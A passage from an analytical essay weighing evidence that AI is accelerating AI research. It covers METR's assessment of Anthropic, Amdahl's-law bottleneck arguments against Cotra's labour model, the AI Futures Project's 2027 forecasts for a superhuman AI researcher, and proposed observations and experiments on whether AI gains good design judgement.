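The assessment is good evidence that people and AI together now develop models faster, but much weaker evidence about whether AI has good design judgement. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR's estimate is for "well specified tasks" and may not hold for messy ones. METR also understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon do so.

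Progress can also double with no improvement in judgement. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. If one idea in 20 works, a team that goes from testing 10 ideas a month to testing 20 will average one success a month instead of one every two months.

### Amdahl's law and the slowest part of the work

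Faster testing helps only until something else holds up the project. Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, using Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering:

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time spent on tasks AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster those tasks become. Suppose a software project takes ten weeks, five for writing and testing code and five for working out what the client needs and waiting to see how people use it. If AI makes the coding 100 times faster, the coding takes 0.05 weeks and the whole project takes 5.05 weeks. The speed-up is 10/5.05, or about 1.98, and even instant coding could not raise it above 2.

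Narayanan and Kapoor list limited computing power and the need for real-world experiments as possible bottlenecks, along with others that nobody has noticed because they don't yet slow progress. They point out that few people anticipated the importance of good training environments for reinforcement learning. AI's weakness at open-ended research may be another bottleneck, though they concede that progress may not depend on such research. They expect rapid gains on checkable goals, such as making existing AI systems more efficient, but doubt that they will lead to explosive progress.

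The main reply is that p itself grows. With s fixed at 100, the effect is dramatic:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.98 times |
| 75% | 3.9 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times |
| 99% | 50 times |

There is good evidence that the share of work AI speeds up has been growing, including Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development work by August. If AI sped up only that 26%, progress could be at most 1.35 times as fast, so progress that was 1.7 times as fast would mean that AI also speeds up a lot of the work that people lead.

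But this reply is partly circular. So far p has grown mostly because AI took over coding, debugging and monitoring. For p to reach 90% or 99%, AI would also have to decide what to build and when to change course, and the two sides disagree about whether it can.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a model that is less pessimistic about bottlenecks. Growth in training compute hasn't sped up, so better algorithms must explain the whole acceleration, and Cotra estimates that researchers must be finding them two to three times as fast. This takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important and more of one can partly make up for less of the other, progress rises with the square root of labour. Researchers would then have to be working four to nine times as fast, and perhaps ten times, because ideas get harder to find.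 In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their speed-up at about 12 times, though METR treated this as very loose evidence.

In Cotra's model, a hundredfold increase in labour makes algorithmic progress ten times faster. In Amdahl's model, the same increase makes progress less than twice as fast if half the work is unaffected. The results differ because Cotra's model assumes that more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, and Amdahl's doesn't. This is partly true in AI research, since a careful researcher gets more from each training run, but it is mostly untrue in the shop, where a new ordering rule takes a month to show its effect however well someone analyses the first week.

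Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strictest bottleneck views, which hold that faster labour makes little difference unless computing power also grows faster. This seems right, but the doubling doesn't rule out a limit not far above the present pace, and Davidson agrees that limited computing power could slow progress later.

### The case for 2027

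The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, draws a much stronger conclusion. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The update defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. It also gives a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks. AI that capable would almost by definition be able to handle broad aims.

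Their largest single reason is METR's report, from which they derive the same factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance by November. They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in "research taste" in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
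| Extend the growth in staff's self-reported speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the share of work that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Run their full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is less impressive than it looks, because the methods depend on much of the same evidence from one company. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the methods are wrong for the same reason. But most of them also leave out the further speed-up that automation would bring, and this omission would make their dates too late.

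In a typical run of Lifland and colleagues' full model that matches METR's estimate, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. This is the most important result for design, but they inferred it from the pace of progress rather than measuring it directly, and a large increase in the number of experiments might explain some of that pace. The direct evidence on taste is less favourable. The shadow evaluations found poor judgement, though in older models, and OpenAI's researchers still complained about it this autumn. Lifland and colleagues also say they reached no strong conclusion about why their earlier model was wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about the corrected one.

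Their forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Their summer forecasts were then too slow. More cautious forecasters were surprised too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

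One can accept most of this evidence and still doubt the conclusion. Davidson now expects the full automation of AI research sooner, but is unsure whether progress would then keep accelerating. Even AI that could do all AI research would still fall somewhat short at open-ended design in general. An AI researcher can test most ideas on a computer, but the designer of a shelf bracket or a bakery counter eventually has to find out how it holds up in use.

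### Observations that would favour each side

Several of these disagreements should produce different results within a year or so:

| What to watch | If judgement carries over | If judgement stays a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow evaluations of newer agents | Experts accept some of the papers | The experiments improve, but agents still drop good ideas early |
| Progress at Anthropic, if computing power grows as before | Goes well beyond twice the old rate | Levels off near twice the old rate |
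| How researchers spend their time | They spend less of it choosing ideas and checking results | Choosing and checking fill most of the day |
| Scores from human judges and from programs | Rise together | Move further apart |

AI companies already have some of this information. Chan and colleagues recommend that they track how many researchers they employ, how those researchers divide their time, and how far the company relies on AI for high-stakes decisions. Reliance on AI for these decisions is particularly informative, because a company that lets an agent choose its next large training run is risking a lot of money on the agent's judgement. Chan and colleagues also propose randomised trials that compare people and AI systems at research, which would avoid the problem of people choosing which tasks to delegate.

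None of these observations would show why judgement had improved. To find out, a developer could train two copies of one model with equal computing power, one only on checkable coding tasks and the other on design tasks graded against rubrics. Both copies would then work on design tasks in a field that neither had trained on, and experienced designers would judge the results without knowing which copy made them. If the coding copy improved about as much as the design copy, skill at measurable tasks would carry over by itself. If only the design copy improved, developers would need to write good rubrics for open-ended work, but not a new set for every field. If neither improved, AI would probably get better at open-ended design one field at a time, and fastest where experts can describe good work in advance.
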